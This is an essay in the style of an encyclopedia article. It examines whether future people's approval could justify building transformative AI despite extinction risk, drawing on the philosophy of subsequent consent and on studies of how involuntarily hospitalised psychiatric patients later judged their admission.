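# Can future people's approval justify taking risks with AI now?

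## The argument from future approval

The argument from future approval is a moral argument for building transformative AI despite the risk of existential catastrophe. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the human condition at least as much as the industrial revolution did. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If the technology turns out well, the people who live afterwards may be far richer and longer-lived than anyone today, and they will be glad that someone built it. On this view, their approval can stand in for the consent that nobody collected beforehand, so the builders may go ahead.

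The reasoning has a respectable ancestry. Parents, doctors and rescuers sometimes act on people without asking and expect thanks later. Philosophers treat such cases as paternalism, interfering with someone against or without their will for their own good, and in the 1970s two of them, Gerald Dworkin and Rosemary Carter, gave later consent a part in justifying it. For AI, the argument runs like this:

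1. If transformative AI goes well, the people alive afterwards will approve of what its builders did.
2. The approval of the people whom an act affects can do the work of consent, even when it comes after the act.
3. Therefore developers may take the risk of building transformative AI now.

Getting from the premises to the conclusion takes two inferences. One is from predicted approval to actual approval. A developer today has only a forecast that people will approve if things go well. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe that leaves no one able to approve, and *a* the chance that later people approve, given that things go well. The chance that people ever approve is then (1 − *p*) × *a*. If *p* is 10%, this chance cannot exceed 90%, even if *a* is 100%. In the other 10% of cases, no one is left to object either (the survivorship asymmetry).

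The other inference goes from approval to permission. Even if the approval arrives and is unanimous, it still has to be the kind of attitude that can authorise an act, and people can welcome a result while thinking the decision behind it was outrageous. The argument also switches groups between its premises, from "the people alive afterwards" in premise 1 to "the people whom an act affects" in premise 2, who include everyone alive today.

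### Why people call it a gamble

In 2026 several people building advanced AI described their field as something close to a gamble, in which someone stakes something for a prize at uncertain odds. When Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic in September, he accused the developers of "gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low but worried about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arising once AI systems improve themselves.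 Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. In October Anthropic warned prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026) reported that warning in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, alongside the 10% to 25% chance that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put on AI destroying humanity. All these percentages are personal judgements that nobody can check.

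Most of what AI developers are gambling with belongs to other people. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares them to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge with a family in the back seat. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers, and they say no. With AI, nobody knows the odds, both the possible gain and the possible loss are enormously larger, and the developers have asked almost no one. Häggström thinks all three differences add to the developers' duty of restraint. This seems right about the unknown odds and the failure to ask, but too quick about the stakes, since ending most disease would be worth far more than saving five minutes.

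Later approval looks attractive partly because consent in advance is so hard to get. In medicine, informed consent gives each patient a veto. Häggström, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, points out that giving every person on Earth a veto would stop any project that affects many people, and that anything weaker leaves some of them without the right to opt out. He concludes that the medical notion does not fit, and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters know the subject. Developers have not waited for that consent. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses them of deploying extremely dangerous technology without it. A well-informed electorate might not say yes anyway. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey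 in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

### Kinds of consent and kinds of approval

One example can keep the relevant ideas apart. You are walking onto a footbridge whose planks have rotted. A stranger who knows about the planks has no time to explain, grabs your arm and drags you back. (The case adapts one from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* of 1859.)

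You gave prior consent if, before setting out, you told the stranger to stop you should the bridge prove unsafe. Consent is hypothetical if nobody asked you, but you would have agreed if you had known about the planks and had a moment to answer. Strictly speaking, this is a claim about what you would have said rather than consent, and its force comes from your aim of reaching the other side without falling. Proxy consent comes from someone who decides for a person who cannot. If you were delirious with fever, for example, the brother looking after you might shout to the stranger to grab you. You give subsequent consent if, on the bank afterwards, you see the planks and tell the stranger that you agree to what happened.

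A developer who cites the approval of future people is relying on a forecast of the last of these, subsequent consent. That forecast can differ from hypothetical consent, which is what people would accept now, with their present values and better information. The forecast is about what people will say later, after the event has changed their circumstances and perhaps their values. On the footbridge the two nearly always agree, because they are thirty seconds apart and you are the same person with the same plans, but they might not agree across a century of transformative AI.

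Most of what people say after a rescue expresses gratitude, gladness or endorsement rather than consent. Gratitude is thankfulness to the stranger for what they did, and it does not by itself waive a complaint. You may be grateful and still complain that they dislocated your shoulder when a shout would have been enough. Gladness only means preferring that things went as they did, and you can be glad without having anyone to thank. Endorsement is the judgement that the decision itself was justified, which depends on what the stranger knew and what else they could have done. If the stranger had been a drunk who knocked you off the bridge for a bet, a minute before it collapsed, you would be glad of the shove but would not endorse it. "Later approval" covers all three attitudes, and much of the argument's appeal comes from that breadth, because gladness is the easiest to predict while endorsement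 is much closer to what permission requires.

Forgiveness, unlike approval, implies that the act was wrong. To forgive the drunk, you have to think that he wronged you and then let go of the resentment. If future people forgave the developers of AI, they would be conceding that the developers had wronged them.

The footbridge example makes the argument look stronger because the stranger removes you from a danger you were already in, while Häggström's taxi driver proposes to create one. Many defenders would say that building AI is more like the rescue. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, argues that plenty of other things already threaten to wipe out humanity without advanced AI, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth a 2% chance of extinction, a figure he calls his "Faust parameter".

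Unlike the stranger, who pulls you back once, developers release one model after another. Häggström warns that if a 2% risk is acceptable for one release, it would seem acceptable for the next, and for every competitor's releases too. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving all of them would fall below one half with the 35th. Approval from the people who had survived the first 34 would not settle whether anyone may risk their lives again.

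### Where the argument appears

The argument is easier to find in parts than in full. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, makes part of it at the end of *The Intelligence Age* (2024), an essay on the prosperity he expects from AI. He writes that many present-day jobs would have looked like a waste of time to people a few centuries ago, "but nobody is looking back at the past, wishing they were a lamplighter". He adds that a lamplighter who could see the world today would find its prosperity unimaginable, and that the world a hundred years from now would seem just as unimaginable to us.

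This suggests premise 1 but no more. Altman is talking about jobs, and he says only that the people who came out ahead are glad to be living now rather than lighting lamps. He imagines the lamplighter marvelling at the present but never asks whether the lamplighter would have agreed to the change. He doesn't claim that a later preference amounts to permission, and electric light carried no risk of killing everybody, so we can learn little about gambles from the comparison. Altman may not have felt he needed to justify a gamble. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quotes him as saying that "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems", and for someone that confident the "if" in premise 1 hardly matters. Some people might not share the gladness. Maginative's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age* objects that a multi-billionaire's outlook is very different from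 most people's lived experience.

The other candidate is *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008), a short piece of fiction by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a "possible future self" writes to a present-day human. The narrator speaks for a population that includes futures of people now living, futures of children not yet born, and artificial persons whom humans might one day create. The narrator says their lives are too good for present-day words to describe. To make such lives possible, the reader's generation must conquer ageing and disease, expand the mind and remove the roots of suffering, and the narrator begs for help: "Please, help us come into existence!" Bostrom returned to the subject in 2026 with a paper on when to build superintelligence.

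The narrator of Bostrom's letter never thanks the reader, though one might expect to find the thanks of descendants there. The narrator mentions tears of gratitude once, to convey how good a sensation feels, and never mentions consent. The claim closest to premise 1 is that a reader who visited for a day would call the place home ever after, which is a prediction of gladness. The narrator is cautious about risk and says the change can be gradual: "At no point will you have to jettison yourself over a precipice." The narrator also warns that many a moth has burned in pursuit of a brighter future, and tells the reader to "swerve if you smell your wingtips singeing". Bostrom's letter presents success as immensely desirable, but it does not argue that this justifies betting everyone's life, and much of its practical advice is against haste.

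The letter's signatories include artificial persons, which raises the awkward possibility that a future without humans could still contain a great deal of approval. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies (people who judge acts by the total well-being they produce) imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it.

Explicit appeals to grateful descendants elsewhere tend to support the opposite policy. Some longtermists, who hold that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority, say that imagining future people's gratitude motivates them to work against extinction. Defenders of speed more often appeal to people alive now, who will die of diseases that AI might have cured. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book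 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that medical research can continue without superintelligence, that narrow AI tools can speed it up, and that brain preservation might keep the dying until a cure exists. Both the appeal and the reply concern present interests, not later approval. The numbered argument is therefore a reconstruction, which combines a forecast that people make with an inference that they seldom write down.

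### The opposite forecast

Later people might also condemn what the present generation did. In *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, Degroot (2026) asks how people at the end of this century or this millennium, if there are any, will remember our time. Degroot suspects that they could remember the arrival of machine intelligence above everything else, but this leaves open whether they will approve of it.

The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a partial precedent. Beforehand, Manhattan Project physicists looked into whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. As Häggström recounts, a report on the question found this very unlikely but still called further work "highly desirable", and the project went ahead with the test. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. Everyone alive today is in the position of the later people in premise 1, looking back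 on a gamble that succeeded. Häggström still counts the test as a choice to risk everything, because those in charge did not know what we know. People looking back on 2026 would have more evidence than one technical report. They could read that senior researchers put the chance of killing everyone at one in ten while their employers kept building AI, and they could be very happy to be alive and still appalled by what they read.

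Future people might equally blame their ancestors for waiting. Bostrom's narrator defines guilt in Utopia as "our knowledge that we could have created Utopia sooner", and people die during every year of delay. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends impatience on different grounds. It argues that most people rightly refuse devastating losses over the coming decades for the sake of benefits calculated over a billion years, because nobody can predict that far. This weakens some arguments for delay. It also weakens premise 1, though less, because that premise needs a forecast over perhaps a century. But approval is harder to forecast than prosperity, because it depends on what later people will think of the risks that developers accepted on their behalf, and we can't infer that from how well those people live.

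## Consent given after the act

According to premise 2, approval can serve as consent even when it is given after the act. The idea began as a remark about children, and philosophers have debated it mostly through cases involving parents, doctors and people on unsafe bridges.

In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin began his search for principles to govern paternalism with a case that almost everyone accepts. He argued that parents may restrict their children because children lack some of the capacities needed for fully rational decisions, and because the dangers they face are real and sometimes permanent. He added, as a moral limit on this power, that the child should eventually see that the parents were right. He described parental paternalism as "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" of its wisdom. He called this future-oriented consent, because it concerns what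 the child will come to welcome rather than what the child welcomes now.

Dworkin gave the wager a limited role, which is easy to overstate. In his essay, parents may restrict a child because of the child's incapacity and the danger, and the expected recognition only limits how they may use that permission. A father who expects his daughter to resent a restriction for the rest of her life has a reason not to impose it. It doesn't follow that expecting her thanks gives him a power over her that he would otherwise lack. For adults, Dworkin relied on other kinds of consent. One is prior consent, as when Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. Another is hypothetical consent, since Dworkin thought rational adults would agree to some restrictions as "social insurance policies" against their own lapses.

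### Carter on giving up a right

Rosemary Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, remarked that Dworkin had not followed up his own lead, and she built a full theory on it. She began from a right not to be interfered with, which paternalism seems to violate. But people can give up some of their rights, as a boxer gives up the right not to be punched. Philosophers call such rights alienable. On Carter's account, a paternalistic act is permissible if and only if the person consents to it in one of the ways below. The list follows the wording that Donald Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, reproduced when he set out to criticise her:

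- Before the interference, the person explicitly consents to it.
- After the interference, the person explicitly consents to it.
- After the interference, the person is disposed to consent, either on request or on receiving a relevant piece of information.

The clause about a disposition means that nobody has to ask for your consent and you never have to give it. Suppose the stranger drags you off the rotten footbridge and runs on, and you never find out about the planks. Thirty years later you are still angry. On Carter's account the stranger did nothing impermissible, because you would have consented if anyone had told you about the planks. The clause moves Carter's account part of the way from actual consent towards hypothetical consent, although the disposition still has to be a fact about you as you are after the interference.

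Phipps-Morgan (2012) explains in *Autonomy and Paternalism* that, on Carter's account, consent doesn't count if the interferer gets it by brainwashing, by distorting the person's desires or by withholding relevant information. Carter also held that consent is more likely if, for example, the interference fits the person's permanent aims or the person is only temporarily incompetent. Both points suit a single identifiable person whose aims the interferer can find out.

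Phipps-Morgan objects that the person has not yet consented when the interference happens, so it is unclear how they can have forfeited anything. But they can state their refusal at the time, which makes it more certain than any forecast of what they will say later.

### Can a later act give up an earlier right?

Van De Veer had made a sharper version of this point. Someone who has an alienable right plausibly keeps it until they give it up. If the stranger grabs you at noon and you waive your right at one o'clock, the stranger still violated a right you held at noon. Van De Veer found it "surpassingly mysterious" how later consent could undo that, and wondered whether it required causes that work backwards in time. Peter Gardner, writing about education in 1983, thought the phrase "subsequent consent" was odd, because consenting, like giving permission, concerns the present or the future.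 If a friend borrowed your car yesterday, you can tell her today that you don't mind, but it's too late to give her permission.

By the 2000s most philosophers had rejected the idea that later consent can justify an act. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Eric Chwang (2009) tried to rebut the objections to it. He answers each one by showing that a matching problem arises for prior consent. Since nobody gives up on prior consent because of that problem, he argues, the objection doesn't refute later consent either.

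To show that later consent is coherent, Chwang argues that consent is the attitude of not minding, rather than a kind of desire. You can consent to go to a friend's favourite restaurant while wanting to go to your own. In practice, he says, this means giving up the right to press charges or demand compensation. Someone with no attitude to the act has not consented, since not minding involves considering the act and deciding to let it go. People can plainly do this afterwards. For example, a graduate student cited a draft of Chwang's article in a dissertation and only then asked permission. Chwang had no desire for the citation, but he didn't mind it, and he told the student so.

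This answers Gardner's complaint, which was mostly about words, but it is less clear that it answers Van De Veer's. People can give up a claim to compensation after the act, because compensation itself comes after the act. But a creditor who cancels a debt on Friday doesn't change the fact that it was owed on Thursday, and Van De Veer was asking about the time before consent was given. Chwang tentatively suggests that "forgiveness" may be the ordinary word for subsequent consent. That would be a problem for the argument from future approval, because forgiving an act implies that it was wrong.

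Chwang also answers the objection by using what he calls the factual way of speaking, on which whether an act is right depends on how things actually turn out. The consent therefore has to come. He sees nothing mysterious in this, and compares it to getting a bank loan today on the basis of repaying it in future. The comparison doesn't seem to help him, because repayment makes a loan a good one but isn't what entitles the bank to make it. The bank may lend the money because the money is its own, even if the loan goes bad.

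On the evidential way of speaking, whether an act is right depends on what the person acting could reasonably expect at the time. Chwang answers the worry that someone might die before consenting by arguing that chance can upset both prior and later consent on the factual way of speaking, but neither on the evidential one. The evidential way also removes the mystery of how later consent could justify an earlier act, because the expectation of consent already exists at noon, when the act takes place. But Chwang accepts that consent itself then "conveys no power at all", because the justified expectation of it is what authorises the act. He thinks the same holds for prior consent, so a surgeon who is tricked into believing that a patient agreed to an operation she had in fact refused is not morally to blame.

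That seems right as a judgement about the surgeon's blame. But the patient was operated on after saying no, and she has a complaint, even if it is mainly against whoever tricked the surgeon. A reasonable mistake about consent can excuse the surgeon without meaning that she agreed to the operation. Phipps-Morgan quotes a similar point from an earlier article by Douglas Husak: even a reasonable belief that someone will consent does not guarantee that an interference respects their autonomy, because people may choose what nobody could have expected.

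If the expectation of consent is what counts, the reasons for that expectation matter too. The stranger on the footbridge expects you to consent because the planks were about to give way and you would have died. That danger provides most of the justification for what he did, without any appeal to consent. In *Monstrous Impersonation*, Thaddeus Pope (2005) makes a similar but more general criticism of attempts to use consent to justify hard paternalism (overriding the choices of people who are competent to make them). Pope thinks nearly all such arguments are either incoherent or without moral force, and that the few exceptions rest on beneficence, the aim of doing people good. He would rather have policymakers openly weigh the benefit against the loss of liberty.

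*Consent, uptake, and wronging* (2025) makes a more recent argument that could rule out later consent altogether. It argues that people who act without recognising that the other person has consented violate a duty to that person. If this is correct, later consent can't prevent the violation, because there is no consent to recognise at the time of the act. Most philosophers think instead that consent can make an act permissible even if the person acting doesn't know about it.

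### Gratitude is not consent

In a 1986 book, Van De Veer offered a case against the idea that later consent can justify an act. A gang of hoodlums knocks you out, which keeps you from boarding a plane that then explodes and kills everyone on board. You are grateful that they knocked you out, but they were still wrong to do it. Tziporah Kasachkoff argued against the same idea in her 1994 article "Paternalism: Does Gratitude Make It Okay?", where she credited Dworkin with suggesting that gratitude might justify paternalism.

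Chwang agrees about the hoodlums but denies that the case is a problem for him. You can be glad that you missed the plane and still not have consented, if you think the hoodlums did wrong and demand compensation from them. Chwang points out that Dworkin never used the word "gratitude", but he also thinks the early defenders were partly to blame for the confusion, because Dworkin wrote of what the child will welcome and Carter linked later consent to approval. Gratitude, welcoming and approval all involve wanting the thing to have happened, while the restaurant example shows that consent does not.

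Chwang's own case involves a prankster who throws your bag into a river. Neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. You can be glad that things turned out as they did and still seek compensation for your waterlogged belongings. This seems right, and Chwang's account explains why. You are glad to have avoided the scorpion, but you seek compensation for what the prankster did, which was to ruin your things for fun.

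A small change makes the case harder for Chwang. If you hear about the scorpion and decide to call it even, you give up your claim to compensation, which is consent on Chwang's definition. On the factual way of speaking, the prank then seems to have been permissible. That can't be right, because the prankster had no idea about the scorpion and no reason to expect you to take it so well. The evidential way of speaking avoids this result, since at the time of the throw nobody could reasonably have predicted your consent. Chwang says that he need not choose between the two, but this version of his example gives him a reason to choose.

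In *Paternalism and Consent*, Husak uses a divorce to distinguish welcoming something from consenting to it. He imagines that his wife breaks his heart by running off with another man, and that he later marries someone he adores even more. He comes to believe that his first wife did him a favour. If the division of their property depended on whether he had consented to the separation, she could hardly cite his present happiness about it as proof that he had.

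None of this helps the argument from future approval, because Altman and Bostrom's narrator predict only that future people will be glad. Chwang's defence of later consent is the most thorough, and it depends on denying that gladness is what counts. He explicitly declines to comment on whether gratitude has moral force.

### Memory and changes of mind

Gardner worried that later consent is too easy to get. Adults remember childhood too fondly, and some dismiss what they suffered then as unimportant. Chwang replies that people are also too optimistic about the future, and agree to things without thinking about the drawbacks. He concludes that we should distrust uninformed consent whether someone gives it before or after the act. He adds that even if memory were less reliable than foresight, we would only have to restrict later consent to cases where memory isn't distorted in this way.

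Kasachkoff asked what we should say about someone who becomes grateful for an interference and then, after their values change again, regrets it. Is there any limit on how many times this person may revise our verdict? Husak has the same worry about Billy, a four-year-old whose father makes him eat his vegetables. Billy may resist at first, later welcome the restriction, and then resent it again, and the idea of later consent gives us no way to decide which of these moments should count.

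Chwang answers that people also vacillate before an act, and he finds the obvious rule of going by the last thing they said unsatisfactory. Someone who said no while sober yesterday may be saying yes while drunk now, and yesterday's answer should probably count for more. There may not even be a last answer, if we imagine someone fast enough to say yes one second before the act, no half a second before, yes a quarter of a second before, and so on without end. And if the rule did work, a defender of later consent could use a similar one and go by the first thing people say afterwards.

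The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed relying on the decision the person made most voluntarily. Chwang doubts that this works in every case. He imagines a creature that likes to wear its red hat, but in its only five lucid minutes decides that the hat is demeaning and orders you never to let it wear it again. Chwang doesn't claim to know what you should do, but he argues that everyone faces this puzzle, including people who accept only prior consent. He grants that accepting later consent makes the puzzle more burdensome, but he thinks a conscientious person should consider how others will feel afterwards as well as how they feel beforehand.

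Chwang may be right in principle, but he passes over a practical difference. Before an act, the person acting can ask again, and the question is settled once they act. Afterwards, it stays open for as long as anyone can change their mind, which is a lifetime for Billy and could be many generations for transformative AI. If people approved of the act in 2100 and condemned it in 2150, we could not tell from Carter's condition or Chwang's definition whose view to take. If we took the first reaction after the act, the people living through the upheaval would decide, and they might be the least pleased of all.

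### Chwang's hardest case

If a reasonable expectation of later consent makes an act permissible, it might seem to permit rape. Chwang discusses a Don Juan who has sex with women who refuse him, and who has good reason to believe that they always change their minds afterwards. This is clearly still rape. Chwang makes two replies, one much stronger than the other.

One reply is that we are probably imagining women who later welcome what happened, which isn't consent in his sense. If we instead imagine a woman who does not welcome the encounter even afterwards, but does not mind it, then "arguably Don Juan was permitted after all". Few readers will accept this. A woman may decide years later not to press charges because she wants to be done with it, and her decision has no bearing on whether the man was allowed to ignore her refusal.

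Chwang also has a second reply, which grants that Don Juan acts wrongly. Suppose that a woman agreed to sex yesterday but refuses now. Going ahead would be rape, yet nobody concludes that prior consent never counts. The better explanation of both cases is that, with something as intimate as sex, a refusal at the time can outweigh consent given at other times. If you agree to sell your Beatles albums for $50 tomorrow and then change your mind, perhaps you should be free to back out, but an ordinary bargain like this doesn't call for as much protection of your change of mind.

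This is a better reply, and it saves later consent from a blanket refutation, but it implies that a refusal at the time sometimes defeats later consent. We then need to know when, and Chwang takes no stand on why sex requires special rules. A natural answer is that sex involves a person's body. If that is the reason, exposing people to a risk of death should be treated like sex, not like the Beatles albums. Later consent would then be most plausible where nobody has refused, as with Mill's bridge, where there is no time to ask, and the student who cited Chwang's draft. But in 2026, some of the people who build AI are publicly objecting to the risk.

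### Husak's and Sun's doubts

Husak thinks the whole debate looks for justification in the wrong place. Billy's father withholds ice cream until Billy has eaten his vegetables, and nearly everyone agrees that he may. Husak finds five reasons for this:

- The interference is minor.
- Health is obviously valuable.
- The method is likely to work.
- A four-year-old is badly placed to decide.
- A father is the right person to step in.

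Husak argues that the father's justification doesn't depend on Billy's later consent. He says it would be useless to tell the father that nobody can know whether he is justified until Billy has grown up and made up his mind. Even a perfect forecast of Billy's opinion would be irrelevant. The father was still right if Billy turns out too stubborn or too stupid to see the wisdom of what his father did, or dies before he can.

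The same goes for the bridge rescue. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, which discusses interference with people whose decisions are substantially impaired, considers someone who condemns the rescue afterwards. Their condemnation makes it wrong to interfere with them again, but it doesn't make the original interference wrong, provided the rescuer didn't know they would refuse consent.

A defender of later consent can answer part of this. The objection that later consent gives useless advice fails against the evidential version, because a father at the dinner table can predict what his son will think. The other examples show that an interference can be right without later consent, which counts against Carter's claim that such consent is necessary. But the argument from future approval only needs later consent to be sufficient to permit an act that would otherwise be wrong, and Billy's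 case doesn't settle whether it is. Husak's list still makes the defender's task look hard. Predicted approval would have to make up for the fact that a gamble with everyone's life is a very large interference, that nobody can guarantee its success, and that it affects billions of competent adults.

Angela Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, argues that consent given after an act can't make the act consensual. In one example, a man with a broken nose agrees to surgery to restore its function. The surgeon also offers cosmetic work, which the patient clearly refuses. The surgeon is very good at judging which patients will like the results, and does the cosmetic work anyway. The patient wakes up, loves his new nose and says he would have consented if he had known how it would look. He has no intention of pressing charges. Sun holds that the surgeon still seriously wronged him.

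Chwang could say that the patient's delight is only gratitude. Sun therefore changes the story so that the patient wakes up upset, though not upset enough to press charges, and after a few years his anger fades and he no longer minds. This is exactly the attitude Chwang describes, without any gladness. Sun says that Chwang's view implies the surgeon did not act wrongly, which she finds implausible. It is hard to disagree with her, at least when the patient had expressly refused the operation.

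Chwang might respond that the nose surgery is like sex, in that refusal at the time overrides later consent. He and Sun would then agree about the surgeon. But the exception would cover surgery as well as sex, and perhaps every serious interference with the body of someone who refuses, in which case later consent could rarely justify an act when the stakes are high.

Sun's main example comes from a real video that spread widely in 2013. Before jumping into a canyon on a rope swing, a woman named Jessica told her boyfriend, Clayton, to push her if she couldn't bring herself to jump. At the edge she was terrified, changed her mind and repeatedly told him not to push her. He pushed her anyway, and once she was back on the ground she was glad that he had. Clayton had her consent beforehand and her approval afterwards, and lacked only her agreement at the time. Sun thinks he seriously wronged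 her. Chwang argues that either prior and later consent can both justify an act or neither can. Sun in effect turns this argument against him, replying that neither can justify an act when the person is refusing at the time.

Sun explains this by an imbalance in the moral risks. Pushing someone who hasn't consented is a serious wrong, whereas not pushing someone who has consented isn't wrong in the same way. So when in doubt, we should set a high standard for giving consent and a low one for withdrawing it. Tom Dougherty, in *Fickle Consent* (2014), also generally gives priority to present refusals, although he notes that their priority over future consent is more contentious. Sun reports that Dougherty makes an exception for refusals that come from a disturbed state of mind, such as when a patient who agreed to surgery without anaesthetic begs the surgeon, in agony, to stop. Dougherty thinks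 the surgeon may plausibly carry on.

Sun rejects that exception, arguing that pain and fear are legitimate reasons to withdraw consent and that calm people tend to underestimate how much such feelings will matter. Dougherty's version also wouldn't cover AI, even if the people who object to the gamble are merely frightened, because his patient had agreed to the surgery beforehand and most people have never agreed to the development of transformative AI.

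Sun limits her argument to high-stakes consent about people's bodies. She allows that property may work differently, since someone who gives a present can't normally demand it back. So later consent may still count in small matters. A neighbour who borrows your ladder while you are out, correctly expecting that you won't mind, has probably done nothing wrong.

### What a defender must show

Someone who wants to justify a gamble on AI by later consent has to predict that future people will consider the risk the developers took and give up their complaint about it. Future people might decline to do that however much they enjoyed the results. They can also give up only their own complaints. The traveller whom the hoodlums knocked out can waive a claim against them, but the other passengers' families can't waive it on the traveller's behalf. Similarly, if later generations waived their complaints,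 that would not by itself settle the complaints of people who were alive in 2026 and had refused.

The prediction must also be reasonable when the developers act. If it came true only by luck, they would be in the same position as the prankster. Chwang requires the expectation of consent to reach an "appropriate threshold", and admits that expectations about later consent may often fall short of it. He doesn't say where the threshold lies, but his comparison with prior consent gives some idea. A surgeon who thought there was a one in ten chance that the patient had refused would have to stop and find out.

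## What coerced patients and deceived research subjects say afterwards

Whether people come to approve of what others did to them is partly a question of fact. Researchers have often studied it in psychiatric hospitals, where doctors sometimes detain and treat people who object. They can compare what patients say on arrival with what they say months later. Psychologists have also asked people they deceived in experiments. Neither group was exposed to a risk to everyone's life, but their answers give some idea of how reliably approval can be predicted and what people mean when they approve.

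### The "thank you" theory

In 1975 the American psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed a "thank you" theory, as he called it, of civil commitment, the legal procedure for holding people in a psychiatric hospital against their will. He wanted to leave dangerous behaviour to the criminal law and commit only people whom treatment could benefit. In a review of Stone's book, Jonas Robitscher listed the main conditions: a serious and reliably diagnosed mental illness, a refusal that the patient was not competent to make, and a reasonable expectation of treatment in a decent institution. Stone's test was whether a reasonable person who was that ill would give up some freedom in that hospital for treatment with a known range of results.

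Stone's test is a form of hypothetical consent, based on what a reasonable person would accept, so despite the theory's name, no patient has to say thank you. It applies only to people who can't competently refuse. But psychiatrists also came to defend commitment by predicting that patients who objected at first would change their minds after treatment and might even be grateful, a claim that researchers can check.

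### How many patients change their minds

*A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's "thank you" theory* (Beck and Golowka, 1988) is an early study of patients at a state hospital. William Gardner and colleagues followed patients from two hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia after they went home, in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999). The largest study is *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, 2010). The table compares these with two English studies, one of patients who lacked capacity (the ability to make the treatment decision themselves).

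| Where | First interview | Asked again | What counted as approval | Share approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state hospital (Beck and Golowka) | 104 | 60 (58%), at discharge | Seeing the hospital stay as helpful | 15 of the nearly 40 involuntary patients who had doubted it |
| Two US hospitals (Gardner and colleagues) | 433 | 270 (62%), some weeks after discharge | Saying they had needed to be in hospital | 33 of the 64 who had denied it (52%) |
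| Eleven European countries (Priebe and colleagues) | 2,326 | 1,613 (69%), after three months | Rating the admission above 5, from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right) | 63% |
| 22 English hospitals | 778 | 396 (51%), after a year | Rating the admission as justified, above 5 on a similar scale | 40% |
| One London hospital, patients without capacity | 115 | 94 (82%), within about a month | Saying yes when asked if "the right decisions" were taken for them | 83% of the 35 who had regained capacity; 41% of the 49 others who answered |

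These results give the "thank you" theory some support, since a substantial minority or a majority of people changed their minds in every study. But the 52% in the American study overstates how often coerced patients did so, because many of the 64 people who denied needing hospital had gone in voluntarily. Among those whom doctors had committed, only 39% changed their minds about needing it.

Gardner and colleagues also considered whether some patients changed their answer about needing hospital only because they were in a better mood by the second interview. A better mood should also have made them more positive about how fairly staff had treated them and how much pressure they had felt, but those answers hardly changed. This suggests that the patients who changed their answer about needing hospital had really changed their minds, although some may have been less certain at admission than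 they said.

The London study comes closest to the cases Stone had in mind, and its 83% approval rate is the strongest figure in support of his theory. But that rate covers only patients who had recovered enough to make the decision themselves. Premise 1 of the argument from future approval is conditional in the same way. Of the 115 patients who lacked capacity at admission, the researchers found 29 (25%) who had regained it and approved. They would probably have found more with a longer follow-up. Even so, we can infer little from the 83% about people who object to AI development today, since nobody has shown that they lack the capacity to refuse.

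Approval also varied widely between countries. After three months it was 86% at the Italian site and 46% at the Swedish one, and patients' diagnoses, symptoms and social circumstances did not explain the differences between countries. Priebe and colleagues compared the countries' mental health laws and found that patients' views were among the most positive in Germany and Slovakia, which had strong legal protections for patients, and among the least positive in England, which had the weakest. Much of the variation remained unexplained. Someone who knew only that coerced patients often approve later could therefore have badly misjudged the level of approval in any particular country.

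Approval also doesn't always grow with time. In the European study it rose from 55% after one month to 63% after three. At 20 of the 22 English hospitals it rose from 45% to 50% over the same period, but a year after admission the figure across all 22 was 40%. Some of that fall could be due to differences in who answered. But another team re-interviewed 84% of its patients a year after discharge and found that the share who thought their involuntary admission had been necessary had dropped from 72% to 60%. A third of the patients had changed their minds, mostly to a more negative view. These shifts are small, and they happened over a short time compared with the generations over which people might judge transformative AI, but they show that Kasachkoff's worry about people who change their minds more than once is practical.

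In some groups, few patients come to approve of having been coerced. Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, interviewed nine Danish patients with schizophrenia at discharge. None thought the admission had been wholly necessary, and they believed that support in the community could have prevented it. Nine patients are too few to establish a rate, and these patients did not think they had been psychotic, so Stone might have said that they still couldn't judge. But that reply could be used to dismiss any disapproval, and it is one-sided unless someone also checks the capacity of patients who approve, as the London researchers did.

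### The patients nobody reached

All these percentages leave out the people who didn't answer. The European study recruited 2,326 patients, but three months later only 1,497 gave a usable answer about their admission. Of those, 63%, or about 943, approved. If all 829 missing patients disapproved, the approval rate among those recruited would be 41%. If they all approved, it would be 76%.

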